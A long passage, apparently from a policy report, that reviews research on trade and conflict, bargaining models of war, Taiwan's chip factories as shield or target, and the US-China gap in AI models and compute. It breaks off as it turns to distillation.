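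Oneal and Russett (2001) argued in *Causes of Peace*, which covered 1885 to 1992, that democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations all make conflict less likely. In their book *Triangulating Peace*, published the same year, a rise of one standard deviation in trade dependence, a fairly typical difference between pairs of countries, was associated with a fall of roughly 40 per cent in the yearly risk of a dispute.

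The political scientist Katherine Barbieri had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996. She found that between 1870 and 1938, moderate trade ties might have reduced disputes but heavy dependence made them more likely. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Barbieri measured a country's trade with each partner as a share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of GDP. If a country's trade is worth 5 per cent of its GDP and half of that trade is with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 50 per cent by her measure and 2.5 per cent by theirs.

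Martin and colleagues point out that Barbieri did not control for distance. Jun Xiang, Xiaohong Xu and George Keteku argued in 2007 that her result also came from leaving out the countries' power, because strong states both trade more and get into more disputes. Both omissions are good reasons to doubt that trade caused the extra disputes. Still, in the period she studied, several great powers traded heavily and then fought, which is rarer in the later data.

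Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade in goods to finance. In his data for 1950 to 1992, open financial markets, economic development and similar foreign-policy interests were associated with fewer disputes, and once he included them, democracy no longer had a clear effect. Later work has found more support for an effect of democracy. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Kosuke Imai and James Lo asked how strongly a factor would have to be associated with democracy to explain away the peace between democracies. Among Gartzke's variables, only financial openness in the 1980s was associated strongly enough, and only with one of two measures of democracy.

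Gartzke's finding is hard to apply to China, which has never let capital move freely across its border. The American limits on investment in Chinese AI have reduced a flow of capital that was already restricted.

### Whether peace causes trade

Companies avoid expanding in a country that their own may soon fight. Peace could therefore cause trade, and the two would be correlated even if trade did nothing to prevent war. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny tried to separate the effect of trade on conflict from the effect of conflict on trade by estimating both at once. They found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict.

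In *Trade Does Promote Peace*, Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) re-analysed the data from that study and one other with a similar result. One had left distance out when explaining disputes, and the other had not controlled well enough for the countries' size. When the equations included both distance and size, trade was again associated with less conflict. Hegre and colleagues also argue that the opposite result makes little sense, since leaders who know that fighting damages trade should take the loss into account. They should, but they could still find it trivial compared with the territory in dispute. Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins replied in 2010 that the finding that trade reduces conflict depends on how one measures distance and size.

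A better test needs a change in trade that is unrelated to politics. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of air transport, with data from 1962 to 2014. Cheaper flights helped some pairs of countries far more than others. Goods from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres by sea, but the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aviation changed little for them. If disputes declined more in pairs like Lithuania and Iraq, the countries' politics are unlikely to be the reason.

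Doubling trade between two countries in this way lowered the probability of a militarised conflict by roughly 30 per cent, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article co-written by one of the study's authors for CSIS, a Washington think tank. As trade grew, governments also became less likely to see each other as rivals. Risk fell most in East and Southeast Asia, with China among the leading examples. A separate test found a similar result using the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

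This is the strongest evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict. Air freight tends to be light and valuable, like electronics, so it resembles the AI trade more than grain or iron ore does. But planes also carry students, tourists and officials, and their travel may account for some of the reduction in conflict.

If the estimate applies to the United States and China, and holds for falls in trade as well as rises, the drop of more than a quarter in their goods trade in 2025 would raise the yearly risk of a militarised dispute by about 19 per cent. Losing all of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, which equals about 3 per cent of their 2024 goods trade, would raise it by about 1.5 per cent. On these assumptions, the tariffs would raise the risk far more than the chip rules would, but both figures are relative increases, and nobody knows the underlying level of risk.

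The link between trade and peace may also be weaker for the United States and China than for many other pairs of countries. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) found that from 1976 to 2014 trade went with peace mainly between democracies, and that the link was weak or almost absent when one government was authoritarian. Ito's explanation is that voters can punish an elected leader who fights a valuable trading partner, whereas the Chinese Communist Party does not need votes to stay in power.

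Ito calls the effect of trade small even between democracies, because doubling trade is associated with a drop of only 0.05 percentage points in the yearly chance of a dispute. But only 0.44 per cent of the observations contain a dispute, so the drop is about a tenth of the overall rate.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues asked why globalisation had not reduced the number of wars if trade promotes peace. They answered that trade with a rival increases the economic loss from a war with it, but trade with other countries reduces that loss.

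In the model, as in Fearon's account of misjudged resolve, talks sometimes fail because neither government knows how well the other could endure a war. Talks fail less often when the two countries would lose more from a war.

Suppose a war would cut output in both countries by 10 per cent and raise the cost of trade between them by 40 per cent, but leave their other trade alone. Let *b* be a country's imports from the rival and *M* its imports from everyone else, both as percentages of its income. If the two countries are alike and buyers can switch fairly easily between suppliers (an elasticity of substitution of 6), the cost of war as a percentage of income is

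*C* = 12 + 0.4*b* − 0.02*M*

The chance that a dispute ends in war is 1 − (*C*/*V*)², where *V* measures how uncertain each government is about the other. If *V* is 18, imports from the rival (*b*) are 10 and imports from everyone else (*M*) are 20, then *C* is 15.6 and the chance of war is 25 per cent. That chance rises to 32 per cent if imports from the rival fall to 8, and to 29 per cent if they stay at 10 but imports from everyone else double to 40.

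The sign in front of *M* is negative because war damages production. A country that buys much of what it consumes from neutral third countries loses less when its own factories and its enemy's stop working, so its government is less willing to give way in negotiations.

When trade becomes cheaper everywhere, both effects occur at once. With these numbers and countries of equal size, the insurance effect is larger if there are more than 22 countries, so every pair becomes more likely to fight. In a world of only two large blocs, cheaper trade makes war between them less likely.

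Martin and colleagues found that a dispute initially reduced trade between the two sides by more than 35 per cent, and that this trade took about 17 years to recover. The two sides' trade with other countries hardly changed. The study then related disputes to trade four years earlier, so that a dispute could not itself have caused the low trade.

For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the results fitted the theory. Trade within a pair lowered the risk of a dispute, and trade with the rest of the world raised it. The average chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 per cent. It would have been 4.81 per cent if only trade within each pair had stayed at its 1970 level, and 3.41 per cent if only trade with the rest of the world had. If both had stayed at their 1970 levels, it would have been 3.67 per cent, so three decades of globalisation raised the risk between these countries by about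 a fifth. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart.

Other researchers have not always found the same pattern. Lee and Pyun, in *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*, also studied 1950 to 2000 and found that openness to global trade goes with less conflict, especially between distant countries. When Ito re-estimated the 2008 model on later data, neither kind of trade had a clear effect with the four-year delay, but both did when trade and conflict were measured in the same year. Ito also reported errors in one of the variables Martin and colleagues had used to try to establish causation, and could not make their method work after correcting the errors. The claim that trade with a rival reduces conflict has more support than the claim that trade with everyone else increases it.

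If both claims are right, the usual form of decoupling raises the risk of war in two ways, because an American company that moves its orders from Shenzhen to Vietnam reduces trade with China and increases trade with a third country.

But trade with other countries provides insurance only if war does not disrupt it too. In the example, the insurance disappears if war raises the cost of trade with third countries by just 2 per cent. A war over Taiwan would probably raise it by much more, since American allies might also stop trading with China. China would then lose its sales to Europe and Japan as well, which fits Brooks and Vagle's estimate that a joint cut-off would hurt China far more than one by the United States alone.

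Insurance also requires that one supplier's goods can replace another's. Martin and colleagues accept that the effect may reverse for intermediate goods that factories need together. A Chinese data centre short of processors, for example, cannot use extra Korean memory chips instead.

### The fragmentation paradox

Two of the same economists later used this reasoning to make estimates for the United States and China. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, combine a negotiation like the one above with a detailed model of world trade that includes the parts and materials each industry buys from others. They extend the methods of Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, which let economists evaluate a trade policy while accounting for its effect on the risk of war.

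In the model each leader states how much a war would cost their country, and has an incentive to shade the figure to get better terms. If the two statements together imply that war would cost nothing, talks collapse and the countries fight. Otherwise the leader who stated the higher cost makes a concession equal to half the difference. The chance that a dispute ends peacefully is

*s* = ((*c*₁ + *c*₂)/*η*)²

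where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the losses in consumption that outsiders would expect each country to suffer, and *η* measures how much the leaders keep hidden. Once the combined cost reaches *η*, talks always succeed.

Decoupling benefits the United States in two ways here. A war would harm it less, and it could concede less in peacetime. The paradox in the title is that both benefits come from making war less harmful, which also makes talks more likely to fail.

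Mayer and colleagues assume a conventional war that shrinks output by 13 per cent in both countries. They estimate that the expected cost of such a war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption. Lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 points of that. China's bargaining position also improved. In the mid-1990s it was making concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, but by 2015 it was making none.

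In one simulation, the United States imposes a tariff that raises the cost of importing from China by 25 per cent. Chinese exports to the United States fall from $556 billion to $192 billion, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls by about 3 percentage points. China would also have less to lose from a war, even though it has not retaliated, because it sells less to the United States and its lower wages lead buyers in China to switch from American to Chinese goods.

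| Assumed chance in 2018 that a dispute would end peacefully | Effect of decoupling on American security | Best increase in the cost of Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | Harmful, because the added risk of war outweighs the benefits | 8 per cent |
| 70 per cent | Helpful for small increases, harmful above about 20 per cent | Between 8 and 13 per cent |
| Below 60 per cent | Helpful, because war is likely enough that reducing its cost matters more | 13 per cent or more |

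A government that cared only about consumption and ignored the risk of war would still set a tariff, of 13 per cent, because a large buyer can push down the prices it pays. The risk of war would justify a higher tariff only if disputes already ended in war more than four times in ten.

The 3-point figure depends heavily on an assumption. Mayer and colleagues do not know how much the two governments hide from each other, so they choose a value of *η* at which talks in 2018 were certain to succeed, but only just. Any fall in the cost of war then creates some risk. Because the formula squares the cost, a fall of only 1.5 per cent produces the whole 3 points. Had they set *η* 5 per cent lower, talks would still have been certain to succeed after the same tariff, so it would have added no risk. They say a better value would have to come from diplomats and intelligence agencies.

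The 3 points also refer to the chance of war once a serious dispute has begun, not to the chance of war in a given year. The simulation covers a tariff on all Chinese goods, and Mayer and colleagues leave selective, industry-by-industry de-risking to future research. Their numbers are therefore evidence about broad decoupling rather than about a "small yard" of restricted technologies.

Like most of the regressions, the model by Mayer and colleagues also leaves out changes in military strength, which are the main purpose of chip controls. It holds military capacity fixed, so it cannot show whether controls make an attack on Taiwan less likely to succeed or give Beijing a reason to attack before it falls behind. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) reviews research in which openness to trade affects how much countries arm.

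### Few wars, and fewer between great powers

Of the 1,223 disputes in Martin and colleagues' main sample, only 134 were wars. A war among several states counts once for every pair of enemies, so there were fewer than 134 separate wars. When they looked at wars alone, more trade between two states was still associated with a lower chance of war, but the result was only weakly significant. They also had to drop about 80,000 observations from years in which no war occurred.

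Wars between great powers are rare. The usual lists include only one between 1950 and 2000, the Korean War, in which American and Chinese forces fought each other. Most of what researchers know about trade and conflict therefore comes from border incidents, shows of force and wars between smaller states. The results are better evidence of how often crises begin than of whether a government would fight over something as important to it as Taiwan.

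Total trade is also a poor measure of trade in one technology. A container of shoes and a crate of processors count equally if they cost the same, although only the processors can affect the military balance. Zeng (2024) draws this contrast in the title of *Microchips and sneakers*, an article about trade and shifting power. Customs figures are also a poor guide to the chip trade. When Nvidia sells a processor made by TSMC to a buyer in Shenzhen, officials usually record a Taiwanese export, so the sale does not appear in trade between the United States and China. Figures for trade in goods also exclude rented compute and downloaded models.

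The conflict data in all these studies end by 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. Most of the changes in trade that the studies cover had ordinary causes, such as cheaper transport or economic growth. If Copeland is right about trade expectations, cutting off trade to hold back a rival may be more dangerous than a gradual decline in trade.

Nuclear weapons further weaken the comparison, since few pairs of countries in the data consist of two nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons also make trade a smaller part of what war would cost. In Mayer and colleagues' simulation, the tariff reduces the combined cost of war by about 0.4 points out of 29. If leaders expected a nuclear war to destroy 60 per cent of consumption in each country, the combined cost would be 120 points, and the same loss of trade would lower the chance of a peaceful settlement by about 0.7 percentage points instead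 of 3. Trade would matter more if both governments were confident they could keep a war conventional.

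## Taiwan's chip factories as shield, target or side issue

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China, and its factories make nearly all of the best AI processors, so any direct effect of AI decoupling on the risk of war should be easiest to find there. Some people think the factories protect Taiwan because China needs them too. Others think that barring China from buying their best chips gives it a reason to disable the factories. Still others doubt both views and think Beijing will decide what to do about Taiwan on other grounds.

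### Who makes the best chips and who buys them

TSMC earned 70.4 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan. SMIC, its largest Chinese competitor, had about 5 per cent over the full year. In 2023, the Council on Foreign Relations put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90 per cent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan makes virtually all the chips that train and run the world's leading AI models.

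North American customers provided 74 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and Chinese customers 9 per cent, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Nvidia reportedly overtook Apple as the largest customer, with 19 per cent of TSMC's 2025 revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

These figures understate how much China needs Taiwan, because TSMC classifies sales by where the customer has its headquarters. When a factory in Zhengzhou puts a Taiwanese chip into an iPhone, TSMC counts the sale as American. Nearly 54 per cent of Taiwan's chip exports went to China in May 2023, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Global Technology Decoupling and Taiwan's Conundrum*.

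The American order of November 2024 that stopped TSMC's shipments to Chinese customers covered only its most advanced AI chips, though in June 2025 Taiwan also put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list. Chinese companies can still order many phone and car chips, and TSMC makes older kinds of chips at its plants in Nanjing and Shanghai. With a licence, Nvidia can also sell Chinese companies the H200, which TSMC makes.

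### The shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chip factories protects the island from attack. In theory, China holds back because a war would stop factories its own industry relies on, and the United States has a reason to defend the island because American industry relies on them too.

Taiwan's leaders, including Tsai Ing-wen when she was president, have promoted the idea that its chip factories help protect it. In November 2026 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington could not win the AI contest without Taiwan, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). His argument gave the United States a reason to defend Taiwan but did not address whether China's own need for the chips would deter an attack.

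Decoupling weakens the factories' deterrent effect on China. The Lowy Institute's *Why deglobalisation brings war closer over Taiwan*, written in 2022, argues that the less integrated the world economy is, the more each side will think it could survive a war. Chip controls have left China with one less thing to lose in a war, though how much that matters depends on how much else it would lose.

Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimate of the economic cost of a conflict over Taiwan in January 2024. It modelled a war that draws in the United States and a blockade without a war. Both scenarios combine a loss of Taiwanese chips, new trade barriers and a panic in financial markets.

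| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
| China | 16.7 per cent | 8.9 per cent |
| United States | 6.7 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| World | 10.2 per cent, or about $10 trillion | 5 per cent |

The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or a military response. Up to $1.6 trillion of that was the annual revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips. This measures sales at risk rather than lost output, so it cannot be compared directly with Bloomberg's figures.

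Export controls on AI chips have probably only slightly reduced what China would lose in a conflict over Taiwan. China would still lose ordinary Taiwanese chips, the work of assembling other countries' electronics and much of its trade with the rich economies. Bloomberg's estimate predates most of the boom in AI investment, so the American loss would probably be larger today than it estimated.

Even a large expected loss may not deter Beijing. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2023 article argued that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. McCallion's *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (2022) also calls the shield a weak deterrent. McCallion wrote it for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours fewer American military commitments.

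### Why captured factories would stop

Some American officials have worried that China might want the factories for itself. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead in chips to two behind. In calling for China to seize TSMC, Chen Wenling assumed that China could use it.

If China seized Taiwan's advanced chip factories, it probably could not keep them running for long. A wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory and goes through more than a thousand steps, so one missing material can halt the line. The machines that print the finest layers are made by ASML and need its spare parts and engineers. Japanese companies supply most of the photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to transfer a circuit pattern to the silicon. Photoresists spoil in storage, so an occupier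 could not rely on a stockpile for years. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines remotely.

The factories need willing staff as well. Collins and Erickson (2023) point out in *Silicon Hegemon* that Taiwanese engineers might refuse to work for Beijing or quietly sabotage the equipment, and that even slightly careless work could ruin production. They quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would leave the factory inoperable.

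Pham and Scholten conclude that the supply network protects Taiwan better than the factories do. If TSMC could make its best chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have a reason to invade and take over the production lines. They call the network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

This protection depends on foreign governments being willing to cut off the supplies. Collins and Erickson describe a scenario, set in 2027, in which those governments might not be willing. China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships stop for inspection. Insurers withdraw, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls by more than half. A Chinese state fund then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage if Taipei agrees.

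In this scenario, nobody has bombed the factories, and Apple and Nvidia still need their output. Washington could ban the sale of new tools to TSMC, but that would deprive US industry of chips. Collins and Erickson call the scenario improbable but think Taiwan should prepare for it, for example by giving its government a "golden share" in TSMC with the power to veto a takeover.

### The target

A government that only wants to deny the chips to its rival does not need the factories to work. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick develop this argument most fully. The American lead in AI rests largely on processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan and that China cannot freely buy. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage, they could slow American progress by stopping the factories, and so would have a second reason to take Taiwan.

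Export controls could turn Taiwan's chip factories from a shield into a target. Suppose China would lose 30 units and the United States 60 if the factories stopped, and Beijing values each unit of American loss at a quarter of a unit. A stoppage is then worth 15 − 30 = −15 to Beijing, so the factories help to protect Taiwan. If controls cut China's own loss to 10, a stoppage is worth 15 − 10 = 5, and the factories help to make Taiwan a target.

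The change matters only if Beijing is already close to attacking. In the example, it changes the decision only when everything else about an attack, including the fighting and the value of ruling Taiwan, adds up to between minus 5 and plus 15. If that total is minus 50, Beijing stays at peace with or without the controls.

China's loss also has to fall below 15, half its original level, before the factories become a target. That has probably not happened, since China still buys so many other Taiwanese chips. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China's economy shrinks two and a half times as much as America's.

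Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would also be a slow way for China to catch up, because American data centres would keep the processors they had. If American computing power stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need a little over three years to close the ninefold gap that Parrack estimated. It would probably need longer, because in a war factories in Arizona and South Korea could keep supplying American buyers while China lost access to foreign parts.

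Denial would therefore make most sense to Chinese leaders who thought the decisive advance in AI was several years away and depended on chips TSMC had not yet made. If they expected it within months, denial would not stop the United States from reaching it with the machines it already has. If they doubted it was coming, they would have little reason to fight over it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick acknowledge that Beijing may think talk of human-level AI is overblown, since much Chinese effort goes into practical uses such as robotics. They also say politics will remain the main influence on Beijing's policy towards Taiwan.

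### The side issue

China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC opened in 1987. In 1954 and 1958, Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 lists three situations, none of them about technology, in which China may use force: if Taiwan secedes, if some major event would lead to secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. It says Xi has tied his legacy to unification regardless of economic benefit. Xi warned Trump at their May 2026 summit that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict.

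The article also cites a Chinese proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. This is good evidence against a plan to capture Taiwan's factories, because Beijing would then have little reason to make its companies do without them. But a government that meant to destroy or blockade the factories would also want its companies to stop relying on them, so the proposal does not count against the target claim. If Beijing adopts it, the shield will also weaken further.

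China's behaviour since 2022 supports the sceptics more directly. It held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Others followed President Tsai's meeting with Pelosi's successor in April 2023, the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te in May 2024 and Lai's National Day speech that October. China responded to chip controls with economic measures instead, such as banning sales of gallium and germanium to the United States the day after the controls of December 2024.

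If chips were a leading motive, Beijing's use of its forces should have shown some sign of it, and none is obvious. Military exercises are limited evidence, though, because they are much less serious than an invasion, and leaders who feared losing the AI race might not show it by staging one.

Wargames do not settle whether Taiwan's chip factories deter an invasion, invite one or matter little. For a 2023 report, CSIS played out an invasion of Taiwan 24 times, changing conditions such as whether American aircraft could fly from Japan, but it assumed that China had decided to invade. McCallion cites a 2022 CNAS game about semiconductors among the works that warn of a Chinese seizure. A useful test, which no published game appears to have run, would give several groups of players the same crisis and let only some of them buy Taiwan's best chips.

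Chips could still influence Beijing indirectly, because chip controls may shift the military balance even if no Chinese leader cares about the factories. People who call chips a side issue agree that this balance matters.

### Moving production to the United States

The United States has pressed TSMC to build factories in America, and the company's planned investment there reached $265 billion in July 2026. If the United States no longer needs Taiwan's factories, it may have less reason to defend the island.

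America's dependence on Taiwan's chip factories is falling slowly. TSMC's first Arizona factory has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, according to the company's annual report for 2025. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes.) On an earnings call transcribed by Zhang (2026) in *台积电法说会*, TSMC said the second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. Taiwan has made 3-nanometre chips since 2022 and began producing 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025. A factory in Japan should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. Over the next few years TSMC plans 13 new advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, and five or six abroad.

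Packaging, the step that combines several pieces of silicon with stacks of memory to make a finished AI processor, is another bottleneck. In August 2025, TSMC still had to send chips from Arizona back to Taiwan for this step. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent before 2030.

Politicians disagree about how fast chipmaking will move from Taiwan to the United States. Trump has said the United States will have half of the world's chipmaking by the end of his term in 2029. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said he did not know how Trump had reached that figure and expected Taiwan still to have 70 to 80 per cent in 2035, presumably of advanced chips (Cheng 2026, *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流*). The same Global Times article quotes Tseng Hsien-ying, a Taipei councillor and former TSMC engineer, who fears that losing money, staff, know-how and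 orders could weaken the shield within two to five years.

The Global Taiwan Institute similarly argued in 2024 that American efforts to diversify away from Taiwan were a sign of declining interest in the island's security, which could weaken deterrence. But in January 2026 Focus Taiwan noted reports that Washington would cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent in exchange for more TSMC factories.

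In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) worries that TSMC's investment will give Americans a larger economic stake in Taiwan and draw them into a war. Goldstein compares the investment to a bribe and argues that protecting factories cannot justify fighting a nuclear power.

American interest in Taiwan predates the island's chip industry, which is one argument against the fear of abandonment. The United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and sent carriers towards the island in 1996, long before TSMC led the industry. Washington ended the treaty when it recognised Beijing, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 does not oblige it to fight. But Taiwan's position between Japan and the Philippines still matters to American allies, even with a chip factory in Arizona.

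An invasion would probably stop Taiwan's chip factories within days, whether or not American forces came to help. The United States therefore has a strong economic reason to prevent a war, but a much weaker one to join it once it has begun. Beijing has little reason to think that American dependence on the factories would by itself bring the US Navy into the fight.

By Freymann's reasoning, dependence on Taiwan's factories could even make an American threat to fight less believable. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, emphasised weapons more. He told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future but that too little spending on its defence would be a concern, according to *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026).

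These replies are weakest for a blockade, because the factories would still be intact and could restart if the blockade were broken. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in blockade war games that CSIS published in 2025, its natural gas ran out in about ten days. The United States would have an urgent reason to escort fuel tankers to Taiwan if it got all its chips there, but it could wait and negotiate if it could get most of them from Arizona.

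Once American factories can meet American demand, China will gain little by stopping those in Taiwan. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that until then, Beijing may think it is running out of time in which an attack would still slow the United States. McCallion advises using those years to diversify supply while easing tensions with Beijing. Washington can do both only if it does not present each new factory in Arizona as a step towards winning the AI race.

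## Whether chip controls preserve an American lead, and whether a lead is stabilising

The fear that Beijing might attack before it falls too far behind depends on how far behind it is, and on whether chip controls keep it there. In late 2026, the best publicly available American models were a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American advantage in computing power was much larger.

### How far behind Chinese models are

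China's strongest public models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download them, while the strongest American ones are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, and the best closed model had 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

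The result depends on the start and end dates used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and the lag measured to that date would be 52 days.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one score, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used in October to compare open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, place it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. They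 caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes unintentionally, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle new work. China's lag may therefore be longer than Raschka's figure.

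All these estimates leave out models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a Chinese company waits only one month. If the measured lag between their releases is three months, the real lag is six. If the Chinese company waited four months and the American company one, there would be no real lag.

A model six months behind can still do serious damage. In an Epoch test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An American lead does not stop China from having such tools, though it may give American defenders a few months to prepare.

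### How much computing power China has

By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. They found that the capacity added each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If both countries' totals grew at that rate, China would now have roughly as much compute as the United States had two years ago.

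RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. Chinese models had not yet caught up by the end of the year, and the United States has kept its compute advantage.

China can keep its models close to America's with far less compute partly because training uses only some of a country's chips. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is on the scale of the clusters companies use to train frontier models.

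The shortage is more obvious when customers want to use a finished model. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. The company planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

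Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful, it will produce under 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year.

High-bandwidth memory is the main obstacle to Chinese production of AI chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign suppliers before the American restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half use a slower kind. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

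Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, whereas Nvidia links 72 in a rack. But data slows down as it crosses such a large network, and Huawei does not publish measurements of this slowdown.

### H200 sales, smuggling and rented compute

Despite the weak orders that Bessent described, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, that would be some 80,000 chips, with almost a tenth of the compute Huawei will produce in 2026. Chinese demand was therefore modest for a country of China's size, but not negligible.

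It was also far below what some opponents of the sales had feared. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. The halt came within days of Washington's new rule on remote access. It ended sales on which the US government had collected a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

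It is not clear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia did most to end the sales. If Beijing refused the chips, Chinese leaders must think they can manage without them. If Nvidia stopped selling for its own reasons or because of American pressure, Chinese companies may still want more chips than they can get.

Smuggling makes it harder to tell how self-sufficient China has become. Engineers who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor circuits made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. So some of what looked like Chinese production was foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. But smuggling alone is unlikely to close the gap between China and the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory that year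 as Chinese factories could supply.

Rented compute is a larger unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written before the November 2026 rule, points out that Chinese companies could rent even Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a cap. The companies that rent out the chips do not publish how much Chinese customers use. Counts of chips by country miss this compute, so the real American advantage is probably smaller than seven to one.

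### The dispute over copied outputs

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch.

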